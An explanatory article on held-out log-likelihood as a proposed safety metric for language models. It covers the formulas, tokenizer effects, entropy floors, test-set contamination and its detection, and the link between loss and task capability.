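# Held-out log-likelihood as a safety metric: what it measures and where it misleads

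## What the score is and how to make two scores comparable

Held-out log-likelihood measures how well a language model predicts text that its developers kept out of its training data. A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to each possible next piece. To score a model, an evaluator runs it over the held-out text and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the pieces that actually came next. The total is higher when the model gave the real text more probability. Most publications report the same quantity rescaled, as loss, cross-entropy, perplexity or bits per byte.

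For most of its history, the score mattered mainly to people who train models. Training reduces the loss, and the held-out loss is an easy way to check whether a change to the model or its data helped. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should also use the score to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included his own company's curve and some objections. Each company's chart shows a line that falls over time. Readers need to know something about what goes into the score to interpret either chart, and especially to compare them.

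### Tokens, base models and post-training

Language models work on tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary, often with tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand entries. A program called a tokenizer splits text into these pieces. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several, and punctuation marks and line breaks also take up tokens. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model processes an enormous amount of text and outputs a probability for every vocabulary entry at each position. The training procedure then adjusts the model to give slightly more probability to the token that actually came next. This is called next-token prediction, and a model with no other training is a base model. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so it may or may not answer a question.

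Post-training is all the training after pretraining. It consists of fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training reinforces the ones that earn a high reward. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) says that, roughly, pretraining supplies the knowledge and post-training gives the model access to it. As Kaplan stresses, pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. It describes the base model, which the public seldom uses directly, so two products built on the same base model share its loss no matter how differently they behave.

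An evaluator can also score a post-trained model on held-out text, but the score means something different because post-training shifts probability towards the sort of text an assistant writes. Evaluators should state whether they scored the base model or the post-trained one.

### The formulas, with an example

Take a text of $N$ tokens, $t_1, \dots, t_N$, and write $q(t_i \mid t_{<i})$ for the probability the model gives to token $t_i$ after reading all the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the probability of the whole text, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

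$$\text{log-likelihood} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln q(t_i \mid t_{<i})$$

The loss $L$ is the average per token with the sign reversed, so that lower is better, and perplexity is $e$ raised to the loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln q(t_i \mid t_{<i}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

Suppose a model has read "She put the kettle on and" and the next words are "made some tea quietly", which its tokenizer splits into four tokens.

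| Token | Probability | Cost in nats ($-\ln q$) | Cost in bits ($-\log_2 q$) | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| made | 0.5 | 0.693 | 1.000 | 0.5 |
| some | 0.25 | 1.386 | 2.000 | 0.125 |
| tea | 0.8 | 0.223 | 0.322 | 0.1 |
| quietly | 0.1 | 2.303 | 3.322 | 0.01 |
| Total | | 4.605 | 6.644 | |

Dividing the total loss of 4.605 by four tokens gives 1.151 nats per token, where the nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. Since $e^{1.151}$ is 3.16, the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.16 equally likely tokens. The word "quietly" accounts for half of the total loss. With logarithmic scoring, a few badly predicted tokens can outweigh many easy ones.

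Two losses must be in the same unit before they can be compared. One nat is 1.443 bits, so a loss of 1.151 nats becomes 1.661 when computed with base-2 logarithms. OpenAI labels its chart "log-perplexity", which by Raschka's account is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities, or the loss in nats. Differences that look small as losses look larger as perplexities. A fall of 0.1 nats cuts perplexity by about 9.5%, whatever the starting point.

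Bits per byte divides the total cost by the length of the text, $B$ bytes, in place of the number of tokens:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{N}{B} \cdot \frac{L}{\ln 2}$$

*Byte Language Models* (2026) uses this formula and counts bytes in UTF-8, the standard text encoding. The continuation above is 22 bytes long, including spaces, so the formula gives 6.644 / 22 = 0.302 bits per byte.

### Why predicting text and compressing it are the same task

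Those 6.644 bits are also, nearly, the size of the smallest file into which this model could pack the four words. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) traces the connection to Claude Shannon's papers of 1948 and 1951. The usual way to exploit it is arithmetic coding, which *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) sets out as the repeated narrowing of an interval. For the kettle sentence it goes like this:

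1. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all tokens in the vocabulary, in proportion to the model's probabilities. "Made" gets a slice half as wide as the whole.
2. The sender keeps that slice and divides it again, using the probabilities for the next token. "Some" gets a quarter of it, which leaves a width of 0.125.
3. "Tea" narrows the interval to 0.1 and "quietly" to 0.01. The width is always the product of the probabilities so far, the last column of the table.
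4. The sender transmits a binary fraction that lies inside the final interval. Picking out an interval of width $w$ takes about $-\log_2 w$ bits, with an overhead of at most two bits for the whole message.
5. The receiver, who has the same model and the same opening words, checks which slice contains the number, reads off "made", divides that slice in the same way and carries on.

The message length is therefore the sum of $-\log_2 q$ over the tokens, plus an overhead that becomes negligible over a long text. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) uses the same sum. If the model's probabilities are right, no lossless code can do better on average. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) concludes from this that all remaining differences in compression are due to the predictor. Conversely, a compressor that uses $\ell$ bits to encode a text implicitly assigns it a probability of $2^{-\ell}$,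 so every compressor contains a predictor. Pachocki relies on this equivalence when he describes pretraining as training a compressor.

The score can be read as a compression rate. Plain English text normally takes 8 bits per byte, so a model at 0.7 bits per byte could compress it to less than a tenth of its size. This calculation leaves out the size of the model. The model is needed to both compress and decompress the text, and it can be far larger than the text. *Language Modeling Is Compression* explicitly excludes model size when it reports that language models beat specialized compressors.

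### The part of the loss that no model can remove

Some of the surprise in a text is unavoidable, even for a perfect predictor. Suppose writers answer a certain question "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and nothing earlier in the passage indicates which. A perfect predictor gives each answer a probability of 0.5, and its average surprise is $\ln 2 = 0.693$ nats. A model that gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1 averages 1.204 nats, and the extra 0.511 comes from its inaccurate probabilities.

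This split holds exactly and in general. Write $p$ for the true distribution of the text and $q$ for the model's distribution:

$$\underbrace{-\sum_x p(x)\ln q(x)}_{\text{expected loss}} = \underbrace{-\sum_x p(x)\ln p(x)}_{\text{entropy of the text}} + \underbrace{\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}}_{\text{KL divergence}}$$

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is never negative and is zero only when the model's distribution matches the true one. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) equates the entropy term with the loss of the best possible predictor, a minimum that more parameters or training data cannot lower.

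The floor on a model's average loss is the entropy, which is easy to calculate for a coin. It can't be calculated for real text because nobody knows the true distribution, and almost every passage of any length occurs only once, so there are no frequencies to count. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) notes that a model's loss on a word can't be separated into inherent uncertainty and the model's error without asking humans what else could have come next. Any working code for a text gives an upper bound on its entropy, but *Excess entropy in natural language* (2011) points out that even the shortest code that a program could decode is longer than the entropy, by a margin that may be large. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) used the lowest loss among the models it compared as a stand-in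 for the entropy, which gave about 0.71 bits per byte on its texts, but a better model would have produced a lower figure. Scaling laws, the fitted curves that relate loss to model size and amount of data, include a constant for the floor, but this constant is an extrapolation and depends on the shape of curve that the researchers chose.

Not knowing the text's entropy does little harm when comparing two models on the same text, because the entropy appears in both losses and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. It matters more when improvements are expressed as percentages. Suppose a developer reduces its model's loss from 0.80 to 0.76 bits per byte. If the entropy is 0.70, the model's own error has fallen by 40%, from 0.10 to 0.06. If the entropy is 0.40, the error has fallen by only 10%, from 0.40 to 0.36. We can't tell these cases apart from the two scores alone. Similarly, a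 flattening loss curve could mean that the models are close to the entropy or just that progress has slowed.

The loss has no upper limit. If a model gives zero probability to a token that occurs, the logarithm is minus infinity, and the loss on the whole text is infinite however well the model predicted everything else. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z: its perplexity is infinite, but it could be arbitrarily capable. The standard output layer of a language model keeps every probability above zero, so in practice an infinite loss usually comes from a rounding error or a filter that blocks certain tokens. A probability near zero can still raise the loss substantially. If the model in the four-token example had given "quietly" a probability of one in a million, its average loss would have been 4.03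 nats instead of 1.151, and its perplexity would have been 56.

### Different tokenizers

Loss is an average per token, and the tokenizer decides how many tokens there are. A tokenizer that cuts text finely spreads the same total cost over more of them, which brings the average down without any improvement in prediction. Here are two models on one passage of 1,000 bytes:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
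| Tokens in the passage | 250 | 320 |
| Loss per token (nats) | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Perplexity | 2.46 | 2.12 |
| Total cost (nats) | 225 | 240 |
| Bits per byte | 0.325 | 0.346 |

Model B is the worse predictor even though its loss and perplexity are lower. Its log-likelihood for the whole passage is 15 nats lower, which means that model A gave the actual text about three million times as much probability.

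Such reversals happen with real models. In *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, Taylor and McCoy tested 18 open-weight (downloadable) models on WikiText-2, a standard set of Wikipedia articles. The Llama 3 tokenizer split the text into 288,768 tokens, while the Mixtral tokenizer produced 328,704, or 13.8% more. Taylor and McCoy then recalculated each model's perplexity by dividing its total negative log-likelihood by Llama's token count. If a model has perplexity $P$ and its tokenizer produces $n$ tokens where the reference tokenizer produces $m$, the adjusted perplexity is $P^{\,n/m}$. Before the adjustment, Mixtral 8x7B looked clearly better than Gemma 3 27B, with a perplexity of 4.10 against 4.74. After it, Gemma was slightly ahead, at 4.90 against 4.99. On a single text, this method ranks models exactly as bits per byte does, since each method divides the total negative log-likelihood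 by a number that is the same for every model.

The 2026 charts raise the same problem. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models nearer to any fixed perplexity threshold than they should be. He also reported that several people at OpenAI replied that the adjustment is easy, and it is, provided someone publishes the byte counts. The same problem can affect a single company's curve. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions a concern that OpenAI's line may not correct for its change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokenizer cuts the test text into fewer tokens, an uncorrected curve would understate the progress at that step.

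Bits per byte puts scores from different tokenizers in the same unit, but the score still depends on the tokenizer, even though many papers call it "tokenizer-agnostic". Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, tested this on untrained models that give every token in the vocabulary the same probability. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, such a model has a loss of $\ln V$ per token, so per-token loss favors the smallest vocabulary. Bits per byte also varied with vocabulary size, although none of the models had learned anything. The best score came at a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens on English web text, 117,000 on Russian text, and 504 on Hindi. Two published tokenizers with the same vocabulary size of 200,000 differed by 0.88 bits per byte before any training. These differences arise because people build tokenizers from data. Common strings become single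 tokens, so even a uniform guess over tokens gives common text a higher probability. When Schaeffer and Koyejo instead cut text into blocks of equal length, without using data, every untrained model scored exactly 8 bits per byte.

They also prove that no score can have all three of these desirable properties once tokenizers give different head starts: only the true distribution does best, two systems with identical predictions tie, and untrained models tie as well. Bits per byte has the first two, so it measures which tokenizer and model together encode a text in fewer bits. That is usually the right comparison for complete systems, but it is a poor guide to how much the network itself learned. Schaeffer and Koyejo examined one 24-layer network that other researchers had trained with 85 different tokenizers on the same documents, and the resulting models' bits per byte hardly tracked their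 test results. The strongest of the four correlations they computed, on grade-school mathematics problems, was −0.30. A gap of a few hundredths of a bit between models with different tokenizers therefore calls for some caution.

Scripts differ in how many bytes they use per character (UTF-8 stores a Russian letter in two and most Chinese characters in three), so the score can compare models on the same text but is little help in judging whether Russian is easier to predict than English. The standard calculation also slightly underestimates the text's probability, because a model can usually spell the same text with several token sequences and the calculation counts only the one that the tokenizer produces. Taylor and McCoy cite a 2021 proposal by Cao and Rimell to sum over the alternatives, but this takes considerably more computation and few evaluators do it.

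### Other settings to fix and report

*Context length.* Later tokens are easier to predict because the model has more context. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) defines the loss as a mean over all positions up to the longest context the model allows, and assumes that the entropy of the next token falls as a power of the number of tokens before it. Under that assumption, even the lowest possible loss depends on the context length. Models can read only a limited number of tokens at once, a complication that *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024) encounters with long texts, so an evaluator has to cut a long document into chunks. After each cut, the model starts again with no context. Suppose the loss is 3 nats for each of the first 100 tokens after a cut and 2 nats for each later token. The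 same model on the same text then has a mean loss of 2.2 nats per token with 500-token chunks and 2.025 with 4,000-token chunks. Overlapping the chunks and scoring only the tokens that have enough text before them removes most of this added loss, but takes more computation. Either method works for comparing two models if both are scored the same way.

Extra spaces, leftover web markup, and the labels around a question and its answer all add bits to the score, but they add fewer for a model that saw that layout in training. The score also depends on which tokens are counted. Marin, an open project for building language models, distinguishes in its documentation (*Perplexity gap analysis*) between scoring a raw text in full and scoring only a target, such as the answer, with the input as context. It keeps each variant of a format as a separate dataset with a fixed name. When only the target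 is scored, the denominator should include only the target's bytes.

If an evaluator joins documents end to end, the model predicts the start of each document using the end of the previous one as context, even if one is a recipe and the other a court ruling. Schaeffer and Koyejo's formula restarts the context with each document, which is cleaner. Many models also use a special token to mark the end of a document. This token has no bytes, but predicting it adds to the loss, so evaluators should report whether they include it in the total. Averaging is a larger source of error. For a document of 100 bytes at 2.0 bits per byte and one of 10,000 bytes at 0.8, pooling all the bits and bytes gives 0.81, while averaging the two documents' scores gives 1.40.

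*Numerical precision.* Evaluators often store a model's parameters in fewer bits to fit it on their machines. Taylor and McCoy found that one model, Llama 4 Scout, had a perplexity of 8.840 at 8 bits and 8.849 at 16 bits. That difference, about a tenth of a percent, is small enough to ignore in most comparisons, but not when the gap between two models is equally small.

A loss is an estimate from a sample, so it should be reported with a margin of error. The margin should be calculated over documents, because tokens in the same document share a subject and a style. Treating a million tokens from 50 documents as a million independent observations gives an error bar that is far too narrow. The simplest valid method is to draw documents at random with replacement, recompute the score, repeat this about a thousand times, and report the spread. To compare two models, the evaluator should do this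 with the difference between their scores on each document, because hard documents are hard for both models and taking the difference removes much of that shared variation. Suppose 400 documents of similar length vary in difficulty with a standard deviation of 0.2 bits per byte. Each model's score then has a standard error of 0.2/√400 = 0.01, and a gap of 0.005 between the models looks like noise. But if the difference per document has a standard deviation of only 0.03, the standard error of the average difference is 0.0015, and the gap is more than three times that.

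The amount of held-out text needed depends on the size of the gap one wants to detect. The validation set in *Byte Language Models* has 18,523 documents from sources that include books, web pages, scientific papers, Reddit and computer code. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI concedes that its held-out sample is small. The same post reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve could be a measurement artifact, which the post's author doubts but thinks possible. Ivanov computed losses on three separate mixes of three datasets each and found that the mixes agreed closely, while individual datasets did not always agree so well, which is a reason to distrust a curve based on one narrow source.

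### Three claims that need different evidence

Once the scores are comparable, an evaluator can say that one model predicts a given body of text better than another, and by how much. People who cite loss in safety arguments usually want to say more than that, and they tend to conflate three claims.

One claim is that loss tracks general capability, so models that predict text better also do better at mathematics, programming and other tasks. Testing this claim requires scoring many models on both held-out text and tasks, and accounting for other differences between them, such as post-training. Kaplan accepts a version of it when he calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

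A claim that loss tracks a particular safety property, such as honesty or knowledge of how to make a weapon, must be supported by measurements of that property. Evidence about capability is not enough, because the property may improve, worsen or stay the same as models grow more capable. Averaging can also hide large changes on rare tokens. If one token in 10,000 of the test text bears on a dangerous subject, and a new model predicts those tokens better by 2 nats each, the overall loss falls by only 0.0002 nats, which is well within the error of most samples.

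Whether loss can serve as a limit on development depends partly on how developers behave. Loss must still track capability once developers have a reason to keep loss high while making their models more useful by other means. Correlations from years when every developer was trying to lower loss are weak evidence that it will. If capability drives the danger, a limit might still work even if loss doesn't track any single safety property. But a limit could fail with the correlation intact, because a developer had found a more practical version of the model that never writes Z.

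## Keeping the test text out of the training data

Comparing models by their loss on a test text is fair only if none of them was trained on it. If some of the text has reached the training data, which researchers call contamination, a model can partly recite it instead of predicting it. This lowers the model's loss without making it any better at predicting new text.

Suppose a model's true loss on unseen text is 0.90 nats per token, but 5% of the tokens in the test corpus come from passages it has memorized, where its loss is 0.10. The measured loss is then 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86. If a share $f$ of the tokens has loss $m$ and the rest have loss $L$, the leak lowers the measured loss by $f(L - m)$, which is 0.04 here. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, reports that OpenAI's held-out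 loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. The leak therefore lowers the measured loss by as much as 1.8 years of progress at the earlier rate, or about three months at the later one.

If two models have memorized the same passages equally well, the gap between them shrinks by only 5%. But if only the newer model has memorized them, the whole 0.04 looks like progress. The newer model is more likely to have memorized them because it usually trains on larger and more recent collections of web text, which a published test set has had more time to spread through.

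### Copies, near-copies and quotations

*Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) describes several ways for test text to get into training data. Test sets often sit on public sites, where web crawlers collect them, and many consist of material that was already public, such as Wikipedia articles. Developers may also store the text that evaluators send to a model through its API and later train on it.

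The usual search for exact copies is n-gram overlap. A program takes every run of $n$ consecutive tokens in the test text and looks for the same run in the training data. OpenAI used runs of 13 for GPT-3. Even a well-known check can fail in practice. Olmo 3's developers publish its training data and had filtered it for test items, but *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 49.5% of the test items of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, appeared word for word in the reinforcement learning data. The developers have since fixed the error.

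Searching for shorter runs of matching tokens finds more copies but also more coincidences. *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) used runs of 6 to 13 tokens and accepted the extra false alarms. *IronLLM* (2026) uses runs of five and gives rare ones more weight, so stock phrases count for little. Formatting causes both missed copies and false alarms. When *Gaperon* (2025) searched an index of training data for questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, the search missed web copies with a different layout and flagged some harmless matches. *Gaperon* also found that some filters meant to select high-quality text increased the share of leaked items, perhaps because a page of exam questions looks like good educational material.

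Developers often use MinHash to find near-duplicates, such as lightly edited reposts. It reduces each document to a short signature, and documents that share many word sequences tend to get matching signatures. It works when most of the document is the same. Fuzzy search looks for similar passages instead, and *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) makes it fast enough for collections of a trillion tokens. Unlike exact matching, fuzzy search can find reworded sentences and reused templates, such as a problem in which Alice has 5 pens instead of the 8 in the test.

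Quotations are a particular problem for loss. A 200-word extract from a test article inside a 5,000-word essay barely changes the essay's signature, so a search that compares whole documents will probably miss it, but a model can still memorize the extract. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023), a collection of test texts for measuring perplexity, therefore matches paragraphs and discards the whole training document if any paragraph matches. It ignores paragraphs of fewer than 13 tokens to avoid chance matches, which lets short quotations through. It doesn't filter code, because lines of code are short and programmers repeat them constantly, so the method doesn't protect tests that measure loss on code, such as OpenAI's.

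### Paraphrases, translations and synthetic data

A paraphrase can share almost no word sequences with the original, and a translation shares little beyond names, numbers and formulas. The main tool for finding both is embedding search. A separate model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A program then finds the training texts whose embeddings are closest to that of each test text. A multilingual embedding model can in principle match translations too.

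Spiesberger and colleagues ran such a search over all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data. They then used a language model to judge whether the closest matches were what they call semantic duplicates, meaning training items from which a model could learn to solve the test item. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of a set of harder problems from the competition site CodeForces. They also tested several developers' published filters on these duplicates. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.57% of the MBPP duplicates.

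Embedding search can miss duplicates too. Only 28.4% of the CodeForces problems had a duplicate as their closest match, so a search that checks only the nearest text misses most of them. Texts on the same topic also have similar embeddings, so similarity alone can't reliably identify duplicates. The judge used to separate them missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which, according to the researchers' labels, one task contained the other. Embedding 260 GB of text also took about two days on eight high-end processors, which helps explain why *IronLLM* uses embedding search only for its fine-tuning examples and n-grams for the much larger pretraining data.

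These rates count duplicated tasks, and training on a duplicate of a task may lower the loss on its text only slightly. Training on a paraphrase makes the names, figures and order of events easier to predict, but the model still has to predict the wording. The same should hold for translations, which help even less with the wording. A 100% duplicate rate on MBPP is therefore weak evidence of how much too low Olmo's loss on the MBPP text is.

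Synthetic data makes contamination harder to trace. Developers increasingly train on text that another model wrote, and if that model was trained on the test text, its output may contain pieces of it, reworded or not. *Data-Centric Lessons* checked its synthetic training sets by searching the original texts used to generate them. That check is sensible, but it can't find anything the generating model added from memory. Spiesberger and colleagues note that synthetic-data pipelines now often produce rewordings on purpose and at scale, and they expect semantic duplicates to be more common in closed training sets than in Olmo's.

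### Testing the model when the training data is secret

All these searches require the training data, which most large developers keep private. The alternative is a membership test, which looks for signs in a model's probabilities that it was trained on a text. One common version, Min-K%, averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens. Unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model gives very low probability, and memorized text contains fewer. Using such a test to check a loss measurement is close to circular, because a text that is easy to predict looks much like a memorized one. Hayes and colleagues, cited in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026), argue that membership tests have limited power on pretrained language models.

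Another test uses the order of the items in a file. If the order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file should assign the published order no higher probability than a shuffled one. As *Excess Separability* (2026) explains, this gives a valid p-value without assumptions about the text, but it only detects the file as a whole, so it misses paraphrases, copies in another format, and items that leaked one at a time. An evaluator can also plant a canary, a unique random string, in each test file. A model that later reproduces the string must have trained on the file, or on something that copied the string from it. A canary usually misses text that leaked through quotation, because people who quote an article don't usually include the string.

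Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, warn that a developer who wants to hide contamination can evade all current detection methods. A test that finds no contamination is therefore weaker evidence when the developer has a stake in the score.

### What leaks have done to measured loss

The most direct evidence comes from Schaeffer and colleagues, who trained small models on web text to which they had added between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test set of 5,000 competition problems. For each number of copies, they fitted a scaling-law curve to the test loss and estimated its floor, the value at which the curve levels off. The floor was 3.594 nats per token with no copies and 0.035 with 316. With a single copy, almost all the models already had a lower loss than the floor for clean data.

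This comparison depends on a doubtful loss floor of 3.594. That is a perplexity of 36, and large models almost certainly predict competition mathematics much better than that without any leak. The curve came from five models, the largest with 344 million parameters. The test set also made up a large share of their training data. At 20 training tokens per parameter, one copy of its 1.4 million tokens is 0.2% of the smallest model's training data and 0.02% of the largest's. In a run of 30 trillion tokens, it would be about one token in 20 million.

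The direction of the effects is more likely to carry over. At any given number of copies, larger models gained more from the leak, so even a constant amount of contamination can make a developer's curve fall too steeply. Further training on fresh text diluted the leak and reduced the gain. In heavily contaminated models, the test loss rose with more training, and one copy was enough to cause this in the 93-million-parameter model.

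*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) also found that the effect of contamination fades. It inserted benchmark questions with their answers into training data between 4 and 144 times and then kept training. The effect on accuracy grew with repetition and shrank with later training. For questions repeated 144 times, it was still statistically significant after five times the standard amount of data for a model of that size. It was also significant for the least repeated questions but not for those in between, an odd pattern that may be due to chance.

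Older studies of ordinary web data suggest that the average loss can hide overlap between test and training text. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) compared models trained on C4, a filtered web collection, with models trained on deduplicated versions of it. All had similar perplexity on the full validation set, but the model trained on the original C4 had significantly lower perplexity on validation texts that had copies in the training data. *D4* (2023) found that, in test sets drawn from the web, the texts closest to the training data had the lowest perplexity. Some of those texts, such as cookie notices, are probably just easy to predict. But their perplexity as a group also changed most when the researchers removed similar documents from training, so part of the advantage came from the overlap.

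The simplest precaution is to report the loss separately for test texts with and without a close match in the training data. A developer can do this even if it can't share either set of texts.

### Newer text, private text and commissioned text

Evaluators can also choose test text that is unlikely to be in the training data. The easiest option is text published after the training cutoff, the date of the latest training data. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) scored 80 base models on 7,000 samples of fiction, news, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and code collected in July 2026. Using recent text can't guarantee that a model hasn't trained on it, because developers' stated cutoffs may be incomplete and a new page may repeat an old one. Later models can also train on the July texts, so evaluators have to keep collecting new ones.

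Each new collection of test text can differ from the last in its topics and its mix of sources, and the mix can matter more. The best model in Tan and colleagues' ranking, Gemma 4 31B, scores 0.73 bits per byte on fiction and 0.25 on C++ code. If code replaced fiction in a tenth of the corpus, its score would improve by 0.048 bits per byte. Tan and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging over fixed categories with equal weights. Topic drift may be smaller than one would expect. On their July 2026 news, Llama 2 7B (2023) scores 0.66 bits per byte, slightly better than the 0.69 of Qwen3.5 9B (2026). The newer model is far ahead on code, so the developers' choices of training data seem to matter more here than three years of news.

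*Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* compares how well each model compresses text from its training period with how well it compresses later text, and treats a small gap as a sign of robustness. A large gap could come from memorization or from a change in the text, and the gap alone doesn't distinguish them.

A growing share of online text is AI-written, and a model may predict it more easily than human writing, especially if it trained on similar output. Suppose a model's loss is 0.90 on human text and 0.60 on AI-written text. If the AI-written share of the test text rises from 10% to 20% between two yearly collections, the average loss falls by 0.03 even though the model hasn't changed. Rescoring older models on each new collection removes this false trend, if those models are still available. But a model that learned from the same AI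 systems that wrote the test text still has an advantage.

Private text is less likely to leak into training data, and a developer can keep the same text for years, which avoids drift. But outsiders can't check that training excluded it, or look for duplicates and odd material in it. OpenAI's curve has this weakness. If an outside evaluator holds the text, the evaluator must either get a copy of the model or send the text to the developer, and then the text is no longer private. A third party that both sides trust could run the test. The developer could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the test file before training. This would prove later that nobody had changed the file, but not that the model hadn't trained on it.

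Commissioned text, which people write for the test, avoids most of these problems but is scarce. Magnusson and colleagues aimed for a million tokens per source and 100,000 for each narrower domain to keep random variation acceptable. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words, which would take one writer about three years of working days at 1,000 words a day and cost $150,000 at 20 cents a word. A large AI company could easily afford that, but most academic groups could not. The writers would also have to work without AI help, which is difficult to enforce, and text written to order may differ from what people write for their own reasons.

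A reasonable compromise is to publish a fresh test set for each comparison, so that others can inspect it, and keep a private one for tracking the long-term trend. If the two sets rank the models differently, at least one of the sets is flawed.

### Why contamination is harder to notice in a loss

A question-and-answer benchmark is contaminated when the model has learned answers, or something close to them, from the test itself. Training on the Wikipedia article behind a question doesn't count, because it only teaches the model the subject. But if the test is the loss on that article, training on it is contamination. Almost any reuse of the text matters for loss, while rewordings matter relatively more for questions. When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned models on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems, the models scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher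 on the other half than models given clean data.

Contamination of questions is easier to notice because an evaluator can reword them. A model that has learned the subject should do about equally well on both versions, while one that memorized the test should do worse on the reworded version. Xiao and Cheng checked this on models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. Accuracy was 18.7 percentage points higher on the original questions than on the reworded ones, after subtracting the same gap for a clean model. Two control models trained only on legitimate practice questions had no such gap. The method fails if the reworded questions are the ones that leaked, but comparing them with newly written questions revealed that leak too.

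A loss has no such natural comparison, because a paraphrase of a test article is a different text with its own entropy. Even a model trained on neither version can have a higher loss on one than on the other. Subtracting the gap measured on a model known to be clean would help, as it does for questions, but a clean model of similar strength may not exist. An evaluator can also plot the loss of each document and inspect any group close to zero. This will find articles memorized whole, along with software licenses and other boilerplate, but probably not short quotations spread over many documents.

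It takes far fewer leaked copies of the test set to lower loss than to raise accuracy. In the experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues, one copy in the training data clearly lowered the loss, while accuracy stayed near its baseline up to 10 copies and jumped at around 100. A developer could therefore publish a loss that is noticeably too low even though the model's benchmark scores look normal.

Xiao and Cheng found that switching to reworded questions hardly changed the ranking of 47 public models, with a rank correlation of 0.997, because contamination had raised most scores by similar amounts. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, though, and contamination has since become a problem for at least one prominent benchmark. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, because scores increasingly reflected how much of the test a model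 had seen in training. A stable ranking is also little help to someone reading a single developer's loss curve, where the size of each step matters and the newest model has had the most chances to see the test.

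## Judging what a base model can do from its loss

An evaluator who has a clean loss for a base model usually wants to know how well the model performs on tasks such as arithmetic or exam questions. There is good evidence that models trained on the same data have roughly equal abilities when their losses are equal, but the evidence is much weaker when the training data differs. Even with the same data, it is difficult to forecast the task scores of a model whose loss is lower than any tested so far.

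### Models with the same training data

Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, tested whether perplexity predicts a model's behavior better than its size does. They used checkpoints (copies saved during training) from six OPT models, which ranged from 125 million to 175 billion parameters and which Meta had trained on the same text. They measured each checkpoint's perplexity on held-out text and its accuracy on 74 multiple-choice tasks, with two solved examples in each prompt. The accuracy curves for different model sizes were separate when plotted against training compute but largely overlapped when plotted against perplexity. A small model trained for a long time did about as well as a large model trained briefly if they had the same perplexity.

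Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models of their own on one mixture of English and Chinese text. The largest had 32 billion parameters. They tested the models on 12 datasets, some of which required a written answer instead of a choice between options. Here too, models of different sizes fell on the same curve. On trivia questions, the rank correlation between loss and score was −0.996. (Du and colleagues used the loss on training text, which should be close to the held-out loss if a model sees most of its text only once.)

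Scores on four of the 12 datasets stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed gradually. These datasets were the MMLU exam, a similar exam in Chinese, and a set of grade-school mathematics problems in English and Chinese. The 28 smaller models in the study stayed close to chance on these four, although they improved steadily on the other eight. Someone with access only to those models would have had no sign that scores on these four would later rise.

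The value of 2.2 applies only to that text and tokenizer. Xia and colleagues saw sudden gains on six of their tasks below a perplexity of 8, or a loss of 2.08 nats, which may well be close to 2.2 only by coincidence.

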